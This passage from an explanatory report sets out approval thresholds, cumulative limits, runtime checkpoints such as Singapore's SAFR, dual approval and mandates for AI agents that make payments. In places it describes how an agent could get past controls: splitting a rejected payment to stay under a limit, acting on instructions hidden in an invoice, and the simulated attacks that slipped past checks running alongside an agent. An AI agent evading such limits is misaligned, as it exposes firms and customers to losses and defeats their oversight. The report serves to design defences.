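The calculation treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a guaranteed small loss. A 1 in 2,000 chance of losing £1 million counts as a £500 loss, which is reasonable for a large bank that makes many such payments. But a firm with £800,000 in reserves would go bankrupt if the loss occurred, so it should require approvals below the calculated thresholds.

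With some adjustment, the same method works for actions that move no money. Suppose a supplier receives £20,000 a month and would complain after missing two payments. A false change to its bank details would put £40,000 at risk. At the ordinary fault rate, one approval would prevent an average loss of £16 and a second would prevent £2, so only the first would be worth its £6 cost. But criminals often target bank details. If one change in 200 were false, the second approval would prevent an average loss of £20, more than its cost. The bank therefore needs a separate fault rate for each kind of action, because a single rate for the agent would lead it to choose the wrong tier.

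### Uncertain fault rates

The fault rate is usually the least certain number in this calculation. With the same catch rate and review cost, it changes the thresholds as follows:

| Faulty payments | First approval pays above | Second approval pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | £3,750 | £30,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | £15,000 | £120,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £75,000 | £600,000 |

A bank that has just installed an agent has little evidence for choosing between these rows. Suppose it thoroughly investigates 2,000 of the agent's payments and finds one fault. The estimated fault rate is 1 in 2,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 79,000 to 1 in 360, so the first threshold could be anywhere from about £2,700 to £590,000. Ten faults in 20,000 payments would give the same estimate but narrow the threshold's range to about £8,200 to £31,000.

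The fault rate can be above zero even if no faults have been found. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no faults in n payments is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so statisticians use 3 ÷ n as an upper limit for the rate, with 95% confidence. After 2,000 payments without a fault, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,000, and a first approval could still be worth its cost for payments above £5,000.

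When the bank cannot tell which fault rate is right, it should average the rates, not the thresholds. If 1 in 500 and 1 in 10,000 seem equally likely, the average rate is about 1 in 950, which gives a threshold of about £7,100. Averaging the thresholds for those two rates, £3,750 and £75,000, would give about £39,000. The expected saving from a review rises in proportion to the fault rate, so the possibility of a bad agent should affect the threshold more than the possibility of a very good one. This is a reason to start with low thresholds and raise them as evidence comes in.

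Fault rates may also differ between large and small payments, which an average across all invoices would hide. A bank with few large payments will have little data on the payments that matter most. It can combine its records with those of similar systems, but it should then allow for a wider range of possible fault rates.

### Split payments and cumulative limits

A threshold for single payments is easy to avoid by splitting a bill. Suppose the agent pays a new supplier's £60,000 bill in five instalments of £12,000, each below the £15,000 threshold. Reviewing one instalment by itself would cost £6 and prevent an average loss of only £4.80. But all five go to the same account, so if the agent misread the account number, the mistake would affect them all. One review of the account number would protect the full £60,000 and prevent an average loss of £24.

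If five payments went to unrelated suppliers and their faults were independent, the bank would instead need five reviews, costing £30, to prevent the same £24. Cumulative limits should therefore add up payments that could share a fault.

The most obvious group is payments to the same recipient. With a cumulative limit of £15,000, the first £12,000 instalment would go through, and the second would wait for approval because it would bring the total to £24,000. The reviewer needs to see the whole series, since the latest instalment looks ordinary by itself. The software should identify recipients by bank account as well as name, or a criminal could invoice the bank's customer under several company names and collect the money in one account.

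A limit per recipient does not stop an agent that makes the same mistake with every supplier. If it misplaces the decimal point on each invoice, hundreds of recipients may each receive a small overpayment. The bank therefore also needs a limit on the agent's total payments. If the agent normally pays £200,000 a day, the software could pause it at £300,000 until an employee has found the reason. This limit must apply to all copies of the agent combined, because ten copies with separate limits could spend ten times as much.

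The period a limit covers matters too. Under a daily limit that resets at midnight, an agent could pay £14,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another £14,000 two minutes later. A rolling limit, which counts the previous 24 hours, prevents this. A fake supplier could still collect £500 every day, or £182,500 in a year, so the bank should add a limit over a month or longer.

The software also has to count pending payments. If it updates the total only when money leaves, the agent could submit several payments at once, and each would pass because it was checked against the old total. Reserving the amount as soon as the agent submits a payment prevents this.

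Even with these limits, a dishonest supplier who learns the thresholds can stay just below them. The fault rate among payments of £14,900 may then be much higher than the average used to set the threshold. Reviewing a small random sample of payments below the threshold makes this riskier for the supplier and gives the bank better data on faults.

### Singapore's SAFR framework

To enforce tiers, a firm needs software that checks each action before it happens. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper describing such a system, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). MAS developed SAFR with banks and financial technology companies. Runtime is when the agent attempts an action, as opposed to when the firm designs and tests the agent.

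SAFR places a checkpoint between the agent and the systems it acts on. Fintech News Singapore lists four components: agent identity, a controls repository, a disposition engine and an audit log. When the agent proposes a payment, the checkpoint verifies the agent's identity and authority, then compares the payment with the institution's controls and risk thresholds. The disposition engine determines what happens next, and the audit log keeps a tamper-evident record of the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome.

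The disposition engine has four possible outcomes. Treblle, a software vendor, gives their names as Auto-Execute, Observe, Escalate and Deny. They correspond fairly closely to the five tiers:

| SAFR outcome | What happens to the action | Corresponding tier |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Execute | It goes ahead | Automatic execution |
| Observe | It goes ahead, with a flag for monitoring | Execution with later review |
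| Escalate | It waits for human review | One approval or two |
| Deny | The checkpoint rejects it | Prohibition |

"Observe" provides later review only if the firm assigns someone to examine the flagged actions in time. "Escalate" does not specify whether one or two people must approve an action, so a firm that wants dual approval above £120,000 has to write that into its own controls.

A firm can connect an agent to SAFR in two ways. With native integration, the agent produces a governance record before each proposed action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the requests that an existing agent sends to other systems. A gateway seems safer for large payments because it does not rely on the agent to report its planned actions, provided that the agent has no other route to the payment system. Both options require a lot of engineering. Treblle, which has a commercial interest in the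 claim, says that a full audit trail requires recording the complete contents of every request and response. An auditor would struggle to reconstruct a payment from a log that omitted the account number.

The checkpoint is best seen as a hard limit with a route to a human reviewer. It does not count as a second human judgement, because it can only apply rules that somebody wrote beforehand. It will reliably stop a payment above the limit, but it will pass a smaller payment to a wrong account if the account satisfies every rule. A human approver might remember that the supplier had warned customers about forged invoices and stop that payment. Charltons Quantum's legal commentary *Singapore* describes the checkpoint as "the machine-speed equivalent of four-eyes approval", which is true in the sense that the agent can no longer complete an action alone.

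The white paper includes examples from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore. Participating firms have applied SAFR to payments and treasury operations, wealth management, and client engagement. These examples show that companies can adapt the framework to different kinds of work, but Fintech News Singapore gives no figures for how many faults the checkpoints stopped or how many good actions they delayed.

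SAFR is an industry proposal, not a regulation. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it does not anticipate the content of future guidance. Charltons Quantum nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors in Singapore will ask about SAFR, because earlier MAS projects, such as the 2018 fairness and ethics principles, began as voluntary guidance and now shape the regulator's conversations with firms. This is a plausible reason to prepare for questions, but it does not create a legal duty.

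### The Financial Stability Board's recommendations

The Financial Stability Board came closer to recommending a threshold for AI payments in its consultation draft of June 2026. For agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' money, the draft listed controls such as "human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value". Another control was to keep agents from accessing payment systems directly, so that a person has to execute the transaction. The Board also suggested audit trails of agents' transactions.

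The draft did not specify the "certain value", and because it used "or", each firm can decide when one approval is enough. A firm could follow this advice by requiring one approval above £10 million, or by requiring two above £1,000, which could overwhelm its reviewers.

Other parts of the draft cover actions that a monetary threshold would miss. The Board suggested requiring human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope. An agent deployed to pay invoices would need approval before opening even a small credit line. The Board also wanted firms to limit agents' access to outside systems until the firms are confident that the agents can use them safely.

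The final report of 15 October 2026 strengthened the recommendations on agents. According to CNA, the Board now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set "clear, risk-based triggers" for when an agent must seek approval. A trigger can be an amount, a new payee, a change of bank details or an unusual number of payments in an hour. Using this range of triggers fits the four ratings better than a threshold based on value alone.

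CNA, DIGIT and PYMNTS do not mention the line about dual authorisation in their accounts of the final report. A firm should therefore treat that line as draft wording and check the final text before citing it as the Board's position.

The draft noted that adopting the Board's voluntary practices does not release an institution from local legal and regulatory requirements. Neither those practices nor SAFR settles whether a country's binding rules require two people to approve an AI-initiated transaction. The answer may depend on the type of transaction and the firm's licence, so the firm needs legal advice before it sets its tiers. If a rule requires two people, the firm has to comply even where the calculation favours one.

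Firms should also distinguish authorisation by a regulator from authorisation of individual payments by their own employees. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes guidance from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority on agents that start transactions, move money or arrange borrowing. Firms must identify which of these activities require authorisation, meaning the regulator's permission to carry on a regulated business. A firm with that permission may still need to decide how many employees approve each payment.

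### Fixed thresholds or discretion

Regulators could go further and set the figure themselves, for example by requiring two approvals for every AI payment above £100,000. The financial industry opposed this kind of rule in its responses to the Board's draft. GFMA (2026), the Global Financial Markets Association, asked for an approach that is "principles-based, proportionate, and technology-neutral". It did not want authorities to turn the Board's practices or case studies into prescriptive rules. UK Finance (2026), a trade association for British banks, also supported a proportionate, outcomes-based approach and said it was not proposing additional requirements.

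The threshold calculation gives the industry a good argument against a single national threshold. Reducing the fault rate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10,000 raises the break-even amount twentyfold, and that amount also depends on the share of money a firm can recover, so a single figure would be too high for some firms and too low for others. It would also become outdated as agents improved or criminals changed their methods, and everyone would know which amount to stay below.

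But principles are hard to enforce. If a regulator asks only for "appropriate" oversight, a bank can defend almost any threshold after a loss, and an examiner has no clear standard to judge it by. Managers also have a reason to choose high thresholds, because they see the cost of reviews every day and that of a missed fault only occasionally. A fixed number is easier to audit and harder to waive when a colleague wants an urgent payment approved.

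Stephen T, who responded to the consultation as an individual, approved of the Board's proportionate approach but wanted the Board to be more specific. He proposed five additions, each meant to "convert an aspiration into an examinable control". One was tested deactivation, which would require a firm to show that it can switch an agent off. An examiner can check this without first setting a limit on automatic payments for every bank.

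A regulator could treat thresholds similarly, requiring each firm to write down its own amounts, explain the fault rates and costs behind them, and enforce them in software. A bank with good evidence could then set a higher threshold than its competitor, and an examiner could still test whether £15,001 triggers an approval. This arrangement is compatible with the Board's call for clear, risk-based triggers. A firm could still choose convenient assumptions, but an examiner could see and challenge them.

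A fixed legal minimum makes more sense where the firm's own losses are a poor guide to how much human review is needed. A bank may save money by wrongly closing accounts, and would then choose too little review if it counted only its own losses. Letting the bank decide is easier to defend for payments where it bears the loss.

### Relaxing a tier on the agent's record

Once an agent has worked well for some time, the firm may want to let it do more without approval, which is called graduated autonomy. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the Mills Review, a UK review of AI in retail financial services, described a "spectrum of autonomy". At one end, people perform and direct individual tasks. Towards the other end, they set boundaries, grant permissions and observe the outcomes. A firm can give an agent more autonomy for one kind of action without changing the approval rules for others.

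The necessary record may be longer than managers expect. Suppose the bank wants to raise the threshold for a first approval from £15,000 to £75,000, which the calculation supports if no more than 1 payment in 10,000 is faulty. Using the upper limit of 3 ÷ n, the bank would need 30,000 payments without a fault if reviewers caught every fault. If they catch only 80%, it needs 37,500 reviewed payments with no fault found, which takes about nine months at 200 payments per working day.

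No realistic record is long enough to justify removing human approval for very large payments. Reviewing a £5 million payment is worth the £6 cost unless the fault rate is below about 1 in 670,000. The bank would need 2.5 million payments without a fault to show from the record alone that the rate is that low. It should keep human approval for these payments, since a review costs almost nothing compared with the amount at risk. Actions such as raising the agent's own limit should also stay prohibited, because good performance on invoices is no evidence of how the agent would handle them.

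The record has to come from the same kind of work. Thousands of correct £400 payments to established suppliers are weak evidence that the agent will correctly handle £50,000 payments to new ones, which involve different documents and attract more fraud. The agent must also be substantially the same. PYMNTS quotes the Board's final report as warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". Applied strictly, this rule would restart the count after every change, and an agent that the bank updates monthly could never gain more autonomy. A workable compromise is to rerun a fixed set of test payments after each change and restore the stricter tier for a few weeks. The case for restarting the count is stronger when the model changes or the agent gains access to a new tool.

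A clean record may also reflect poor checking. In its draft, the Board suggested investigating cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. If reviewers rejected none of 37,500 payments, the agent may be excellent, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Before relying on their record, the bank can test the reviewers by placing known faults, called seeded errors, in their queue.

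The bank can relax a tier gradually. It could first allow payments between £15,000 and £20,000 to go ahead after a two-hour hold and be reviewed later, then raise the upper amount only after several months. It should keep reviewing a random sample so that it can still estimate the fault rate, although sampling will produce evidence much more slowly. If the bank reviews 5% of 200 daily payments, another 37,500 reviews will take 15 years. It will have to rely more on supplier complaints and account reconciliation to notice if the agent gets worse.

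Tightening a tier should therefore be much quicker than relaxing it. The Board's draft recommended defining triggers for moving between forms of oversight, based on performance or on users' requests. The bank's software could automatically restore the approval requirement after one serious fault, an unexplained rise in rejected payments or a change to the agent. Some will be false alarms, but a few days of extra reviews usually cost less than letting a faulty agent continue.

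The team that benefits from relaxing a tier should not decide whether to relax it. The draft advised firms to assign monitoring of a deployed system to staff who had not designed or developed it. In a bank, the payments team could propose a higher threshold and the independent risk function could approve it until a set date, when the old threshold would return unless someone renewed the change. The agent must have no access to the settings that define its tier.

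## Dual approval for payments prepared by an AI agent

Suppose a building company's AI agent proposes to pay a steel supplier £480,000. The day before, two employees read an email sent in the supplier's name and updated the supplier's record with the new bank details it gave. The agent reports that the invoice matches the purchase order and that the account number matches the supplier's record. Both statements are true, but if a criminal sent the email, the matching account number doesn't show that the account belongs to the supplier.

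A payment this large falls in the company's two-approval tier, so the finance manager and the treasurer must both approve it. The change of bank details also went through two people, but both relied on the same email. The finance manager and the treasurer therefore need evidence that comes from neither the email nor the agent. The company also has to make sure that the payment sent is the one they approved.

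### Intent, authorisation and settlement

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), divides a payment into three layers. In the intent layer, an AI system works out what its user wants and turns that into a structured proposal. In the authorisation layer, fixed rules determine whether the proposal may proceed. In the settlement layer, a payment system moves the money and makes the transfer final. The building company's agent works only in the intent layer, matching the invoice to the order and drafting the payment. The company's payment software and its two approvers control authorisation, and its bank settles the payment.

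The layers are separate because a large language model can respond differently to the same input, whereas a payment system has to apply its rules the same way every time. An agent's mistake does little harm while it is only a proposal. Davidovic and Tourpe offer this layered model as a design principle, and not every existing payment system follows it.

People don't fit well in a layer of fixed rules, because a tired treasurer may be no more consistent than the agent. Software can at least enforce the requirement for two valid approvals. Davidovic and Tourpe want human approval for high-value or high-risk payments, but warn that it is not enough alone, particularly when time is short or several things fail at once.

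In their model, a proposal that fails the authorisation rules may go back to the agent for revision. This is useful when an invoice number is missing. But an agent told that £480,000 is over a limit could resubmit it as five payments of £96,000. The company should therefore keep the rejected version attached to the revised one and pass the case to an employee after a second rejection.

### 1. Let the agent prepare but not release

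The agent needs its own identity in the payment system. If it works through the finance manager's login, the log will list her as the preparer of a payment she later approved. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026), which proposes a design for controlling financial agents, recommends a separate identity for each running copy of an agent and a named person who answers for it.

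That identity should be allowed to draft payments, but not to release them, add users or change anyone's permissions. In an example from *Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, an agent can use its session credential to review invoices and propose payments, but the system rejects the same credential as authority to pay.

The company can let the agent enter drafts on the bank's website or restrict it to an internal queue, from which other software passes approved payments to the bank. Direct entry is easier to set up, but the queue keeps bank credentials away from the agent, which is probably worth the extra work for payments of this size.

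The log should also distinguish an agent's standing permission from a person's approval of a specific action. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a way for agents to prove their identity in which each signed action carries one marker if the agent is acting within its standing permission and another if a person has approved that specific action. Without the second marker, an investigator could mistake a general permission to pay suppliers for approval of the steel payment.

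A payment released under the agent's identity is a clear sign that dual approval has failed. Activity under an employee's name while she is on holiday is also a sign of failure, because the agent or a colleague may be using her login. The company can check every month that the agent cannot release payments by trying to release £1 with its credentials.

### 2. Set hard limits outside the model

A cap on the amount would do little to protect the steel payment, because the company does owe about £480,000. A better hard limit would block payments to any supplier whose account details changed in the past ten working days until an employee records that the supplier has confirmed the change. The company's software has to enforce this rule, since the bank does not know when a supplier's record changed. The bank can still enforce a cap on the amount, which would hold even if an attacker took over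 the company's systems.

Gong and colleagues compared three ways of controlling an agent, using a prototype and 36 simulated attacks. All 36 attacks succeeded when the agent had direct access to the payment system. When the software that ran the agent checked each action first, 20 still succeeded. None succeeded when a separate system checked each action and issued a single-use authorisation for exactly that action. All three methods allowed the eight legitimate actions.

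The checks that ran alongside the agent blocked payments with excessive amounts or missing approvals, but did not stop an attacker from changing the recipient after the check or reusing an authorisation. The separate system let none of these attacks through, but this is limited evidence of its security, because it was designed to reject them and Gong and colleagues used no live AI model. The test shows which attacks each arrangement allows, but not how often they would happen.

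Simple rules are easier to trust. *Mandato* (2026), another proposed control system, keeps its rule language too limited for general programming so that each condition can be explained in one line.

Rules can also conflict. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that handle money, approves an action if any applicable policy permits it. Suppose the company's ordinary policy does not allow payments to recently changed accounts, but an old emergency policy allows payments of up to £500,000 to any supplier. The steel payment would pass under the emergency policy. AESP requires a person to authorise any change that widens an agent's permissions, but that person would have to notice how the new policy interacts with the old ones. For large payments, it seems safer to apply the strictest policy and accept that more legitimate payments will be stopped.

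A limit that never blocks anything may be too loose, or someone may have switched it off, so the company should occasionally test it with a payment it should block. The company should also look for clusters of first payments to new accounts on the eleventh working day, which could mean that someone has learned the rule.

### 3. Show the approvers the source documents

The finance manager should see the invoice, the purchase order, the delivery record and the email that changed the bank details. The approval screen should also use the company's own records to show that the account changed yesterday and that the previous 31 payments went to a different account. An agent's summary could omit these facts even if everything in it were true.

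Gong and colleagues distinguish a model's explanation of its proposal from the record of which rules the proposal passed. The explanation may help an approver find a problem, but it has no authority. The company can show the approver the agent's summary from the start, which is quicker but encourages automation bias, or hide it until she has recorded her own view. Hiding the summary adds little work if the company makes only a few payments of this size each month.

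The company also has to decide whether both approvers should check everything. The finance manager could verify the delivery and the price while the treasurer verifies the bank details. They would then use different evidence, but only one person would check for each fault. Because the change of account is the main danger here, both should look at how the company confirmed it. Their agreement is worth little if they share the same wrong assumption, as the approvers at Citibank did in the Revlon case.

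The approval step is failing if people approve payments within seconds or never open the documents. Approval notes that repeat the agent's wording are another warning sign.

### 4. Confirm new bank details through a known contact

Someone must now ask the supplier whether it changed banks, using a phone number that the company held before the email arrived. A number in the email may belong to the criminal, and so may a number that the agent supplies, because the agent may have taken it from the same email. The caller should ask the supplier to read out its account number, because a busy person can too easily say yes if the caller reads out the number and asks whether it is right.

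The company can also use Confirmation of Payee, a UK service that compares the payee's name with the name on the account. It could also send £1 and ask whether it arrived. Both checks catch typing errors, but a criminal may open an account in a similar name, and the test payment is useful only if the answer comes from the known contact. If one change of bank details in 200 is false, the average loss on an unchecked £480,000 payment is £2,400, so a ten-minute phone call is worth making.

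The engineering company Arup lost about US$25 million in 2024 because nobody made such a call. An employee in Hong Kong received a message in the name of the company's chief financial officer, asking for confidential transactions. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Hong Kong police described the case in February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

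Calling head office on a number from the company's directory before paying would probably have exposed the fraud. A second approver who joined the same video call might have been fooled too.

The company should search its call records for numbers that first appeared in the request to change the account, and for calls made after the payment went out. Either would mean that employees are completing the form without doing the check. The company should also make sure that whoever updated the supplier's record does not make the call.

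If the supplier knows nothing about a new account, the company should stop the payment, restore the old details and warn its bank. The supplier's accounts manager may instead confirm the change and read out the correct number.

### 5. Tie the approval to the exact payment

The finance manager approves the £480,000 payment at 2 p.m. on Monday. An hour later the supplier sends a corrected invoice for £486,000, and the agent updates the draft. Her approval must not carry over to the new amount, because the payment software can't distinguish this innocent correction from a fraudulent one.

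Software can enforce this with a digest, a short code that it computes from the payee, account number, amount and other details. Changing even one character in those details changes the digest. Each approver signs the digest, and the payment system computes it again before releasing the money. *Provable Compliance* describes a system that authorises a payment file only after two approvers have approved the same digest. Each authorisation should also work only once, or a repeated instruction could pay the supplier twice.

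UK payment firms follow a similar rule when they apply strong customer authentication, which requires customers to prove their identity in two independent ways. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*, the customer must see the amount and the payee, and changing either must invalidate the authentication code. The government plans to revoke these requirements so that the FCA can write more flexible ones, according to Mondaq's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026). Even if the requirements change, the building company would have good reason to tie each approval to the amount and payee.

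The rule is looser for batches, where the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. Suppose a batch contains £480,000 for the steel supplier and £2,000 for a cleaning firm. Swapping the two amounts would leave the total and the payees unchanged, so the company's own digest should cover every line. But people cannot realistically read every line of a very large batch. According to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA), one file may contain thousands of account numbers. The company should take large payments out of batches and have people approve them separately.

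Binding each approval to an exact transaction fails if approvers can't see what they are signing. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. Several people had to approve transfers from the wallet, and they approved what looked like a routine one. But the attackers had tampered with the software that displayed the transaction, so the approvers signed a different one that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

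Bybit lacked an independent display of the transaction each person was signing. This is also covered by the FCA's rule, which requires firms to protect the authenticity and integrity of what the customer sees. The building company should generate its approval screen from the payment order itself, using software the agent cannot change. It could also have the treasurer approve on a separate device, so that one infected computer cannot mislead both approvers.

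The company can choose which payment details to bind to the approvals. If it leaves out the account number, an attacker can redirect an approved payment. If it includes every comment in the file, correcting a spelling mistake will cancel both approvals, and staff will soon ask for a way around the control. A payment that differs from its approved version clearly shows that the binding has failed. If staff often edit drafts but the software never cancels an approval, the binding probably isn't working either.

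### 6. Refuse by default when time runs out

The finance manager approves the corrected payment on Monday afternoon, but the treasurer is on a long flight. The company allows 24 hours for both approvals. If the treasurer's doesn't arrive in time, the software should refuse the payment and cancel the finance manager's approval. It must never treat a missing response as approval, because an attacker could then succeed by choosing a time when the treasurer is away.

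Gong and colleagues apply the same principle to technical failures. If the system cannot verify an approval, a policy or the agent's authority, the payment does not go ahead.

A short deadline leaves less time for circumstances to change, but causes more refusals. Twenty-four hours is reasonable for an invoice due next week, but some instant payments allow only seconds. The software could alert a deputy treasurer after four hours, which would avoid many refusals without removing an approval. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that waiting for human approval can also increase liquidity risk, the risk of not having cash where and when a firm needs it, and make hedging less effective.

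An increase in expired payments suggests that the company has too few approvers or too short a deadline. Approvals that arrive in bulk just before the deadline are more worrying, since approvers may be clearing the queue without reading the payments.

### 7. Reconcile against the bank's own record

The deputy treasurer approves the payment on Tuesday morning, and the bank sends £486,000. An employee who took no part in it then downloads the statement from the bank and compares it with the approved payee, account and amount. The company could do this once a day, but for its largest payments it should check within the hour, while the bank may still be able to have the money frozen.

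The February 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank shows why the evidence has to be independent. Thieves used stolen credentials to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 instructions to pay nearly $1 billion from the central bank's account. Five went through, totalling $101 million. A misspelt name helped stop $20 million on its way to Sri Lanka, but $81 million reached the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos.

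The thieves had also interfered with Bangladesh Bank's local record of its payment messages, so staff did not see the transfers immediately. Weekends in Bangladesh and the United States and a public holiday in the Philippines delayed the response further. Promptly reconciling payments against a record that the thieves could not alter might have helped the bank freeze some of the money, but it would not have prevented the transfers. Preventing them would have required a second approval that the thieves could not give with the stolen credentials.

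Reconciliation can also check whether the company received what it paid for. The prototype that Gong and colleagues built keeps a transaction open if the payment succeeds but the service never arrives. It records how long each discrepancy has been open, when to escalate it and who may write it off. The building company should similarly check that the steel arrived. Its reconciliation is failing if old discrepancies accumulate, if employees make unexplained adjustments to balance the books, or if the employee who reconciles payments relies on a report from the agent.

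### Mandates for a customer's agent

Many consumer agents would lose their purpose if customers had to approve every payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical standard for purchases by AI agents, uses mandates, which are signed permissions that let an agent act within set rules. Suppose a customer wants an agent to buy a particular washing machine for no more than £600 by Friday. She approves those conditions on a screen that must not rely on an AI model. Her approval creates an open mandate, which contains the conditions and identifies the agent's digital key.

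When the agent finds the machine for £570, the shop signs the exact order. The agent then signs a closed mandate for that order and presents it with the open mandate. The shop checks that the order meets the customer's conditions, and the company holding her payment details checks the payment. According to *ActWithin* (2026), a paper on batches of delegated payments, AP2 binds the payment to the payee, the amount, the payment method and the order.

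A mandate is closer to a hard limit than to dual approval, because nobody besides the agent judges the purchase. The agent could choose an unreliable shop and still satisfy every condition. An early expiry date and narrow conditions protect the customer better, but she may then have to approve more purchases herself.

She also needs protection against an agent using one permission to buy several machines. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. But AP2 treats agents as potential attackers, so a rule that depends on the agent's compliance is weak. *ActWithin* notes that AP2's implementation guidance describes fixed software checks around the agent's signing key, which would enforce the rule even if the agent tried to break it.

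Companies can use mandates for small, repeated payments. *Provable Compliance* gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month on approved cloud services. The building company could set similar limits for routine supplies while excluding payments to any account that changed recently. The steel payment would still need two approvals. If customers later dispute many purchases that met the rules, the mandates are probably too broad.

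Direct Debit, an older payment method, also uses mandates, which let a business collect agreed payments from a customer's bank account. In September 2026 GoCardless, a payments company, let donors to the charity Trussell set up a mandate through a conversation with an AI agent. The donor still confirmed the arrangement in GoCardless' own checkout, according to *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026). This separate confirmation is a sensible control. GoCardless also considers Direct Debit well suited to agents, partly because customers can cancel at any time, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

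Payment law does not yet fully cover mandates. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that most payment rules require a link between each payment and an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. With a mandate, the customer has approved only a set of conditions, perhaps weeks before the AI agent chooses what to buy. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, adds that current UK and EU authentication rules do not explicitly cover an agent that starts a payment. A temporary token showing that the customer has already proved her identity might solve this, but firms may need to ask regulators whether it is enough.

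It is also unclear who pays when an agent exceeds its mandate. Freshfields suggests that regulators might borrow from UK rules on scams in which a customer sends the money herself. Her bank must usually reimburse her, up to £85,000, and splits the cost equally with the receiving bank. Even if such a rule covered the building company, it would leave £395,000 of a £480,000 loss uncovered.

These rules may change soon. HM Treasury opened its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) in July, and Mondaq reports that the Treasury asked how consent, authentication and liability should work for payments by agents. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA also plans a framework covering agents' identity and delegated authority.

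### Cooling-off periods and vulnerable consumers

A cooling-off period is a wait before a payment settles, during which someone can cancel it. The building company could hold the first payment to a changed account for three working days and immediately tell all its existing contacts at the supplier about the change. If the email was false, the real supplier would have time to object. Without that notice, the company would probably not discover the fraud during the wait.

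At an interest rate of 5% a year, waiting three days for £480,000 costs the supplier about £200. The company can often avoid this cost by starting the wait when the bank details change, before the invoice is due. Delaying every payment by three days would hurt suppliers without addressing any particular danger.

UK payment firms may delay a payment for up to 72 hours if they suspect fraud, according to Mondaq. The building company's bank might not suspect fraud, since the payment would match a real invoice, so the company needs its own waiting period before paying into a changed account.

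Consumers may need a delay when a scammer has persuaded them to act quickly. Roberts proposes letting retail customers choose a second approver for large payments. An ageing parent who manages money well could name a spouse or child while nobody is under pressure. Roberts would also require the second approver to agree to any change in the thresholds. Otherwise, a scammer could persuade the parent to raise the threshold and then send the money.

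Relatives can misuse this role. A son who can approve payments but not start them cannot take his mother's money directly, but he could block a gift to his sister or learn about spending that she wanted to keep private. The bank should let the mother choose what he sees and give her a way to remove him. Requiring his consent would let him keep the role against her wishes, but removing him immediately would help a scammer. A reasonable compromise is to remove him after a week's wait and a private conversation between her and the bank.

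For customers who don't want to involve their family, Roberts suggests a company that reviews large payments and could guarantee those it approves. If one in 1,000 approved payments turned out to be a scam, guaranteeing a £20,000 payment would cost the company £20 on average, which it would have to charge for. The guarantee would give the company a reason to check carefully, but also to refuse legitimate payments that are unusual.

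Roberts expects the system to work more easily for pension withdrawals and investment accounts than for everyday banking, because those transactions are less frequent and less urgent. A bank could start with those transactions and measure how many scams the second approvers stop and how many legitimate payments they delay. If an AI agent manages the customer's account, the second approver's consent must be a requirement that neither the customer nor the agent can waive.

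### Emergency payments

When a payment cannot wait for the usual approvers, the company should first try to replace the missing approver with a deputy from a board-approved list, with someone on call outside office hours. A director who is available to authorise a bypass of dual approval can instead review the payment as the second approver. A bypass is therefore necessary only when the company can reach just one authorised person.

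The board should decide in advance who that person may be, for example the finance director or the treasurer. This person may waive the second approval but not the first, and only for payments up to a set amount to an account the company has paid before. The agent must have no access to this route, since a hidden instruction in an invoice could cause it to declare an emergency.

Urgency is a poor reason to trust a payment because scammers often create it. Suppose, as before, that one change of bank details in 200 is false, the first approver catches 80% of the false ones and the second would catch half of the rest. Without a confirmation call, skipping the second approval for the £480,000 payment adds an average loss of £240, which is less than a £500 late fee. If one urgent request in 20 is false, the average added loss rises to £2,400, which is more than the fee.

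Recently changed accounts should therefore never qualify. If the steel supplier threatens to stop a delivery that afternoon, an employee can call its known number and confirm the account within minutes. The deputy treasurer can then approve the payment in the normal way.

Gong and colleagues recommend defining a manual payment process before a system outage, including who may approve payments, what evidence they need and how the company will reconcile the payments later. Employees must enter each manual payment in the normal records before the agent resumes work. Otherwise, the agent may treat a paid invoice as unpaid and propose paying it again.

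In an emergency, any approver should be able to hold the steel payment alone, but releasing it should again require two people. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that attackers could abuse a stop mechanism to disrupt payments. The company should therefore record who uses it, and hold the affected payment or pause the affected agent before shutting down the whole system.

After a bypass, someone outside the payments team should review the payment by the next working day. The reviewer should complete the missing approval using the original documents, as if the payment were still pending, and call the payee on a known number. If anything is wrong, the reviewer should contact the bank immediately. The review should also check whether the emergency was real. The finance director's emergency access should expire automatically after the payment. If the company uses the bypass more than once or twice a quarter,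 the risk function should find out why. The cause may be ordinary, such as invoices reaching the agent on the day they are due.

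## Supervising trading systems that act faster than people can approve

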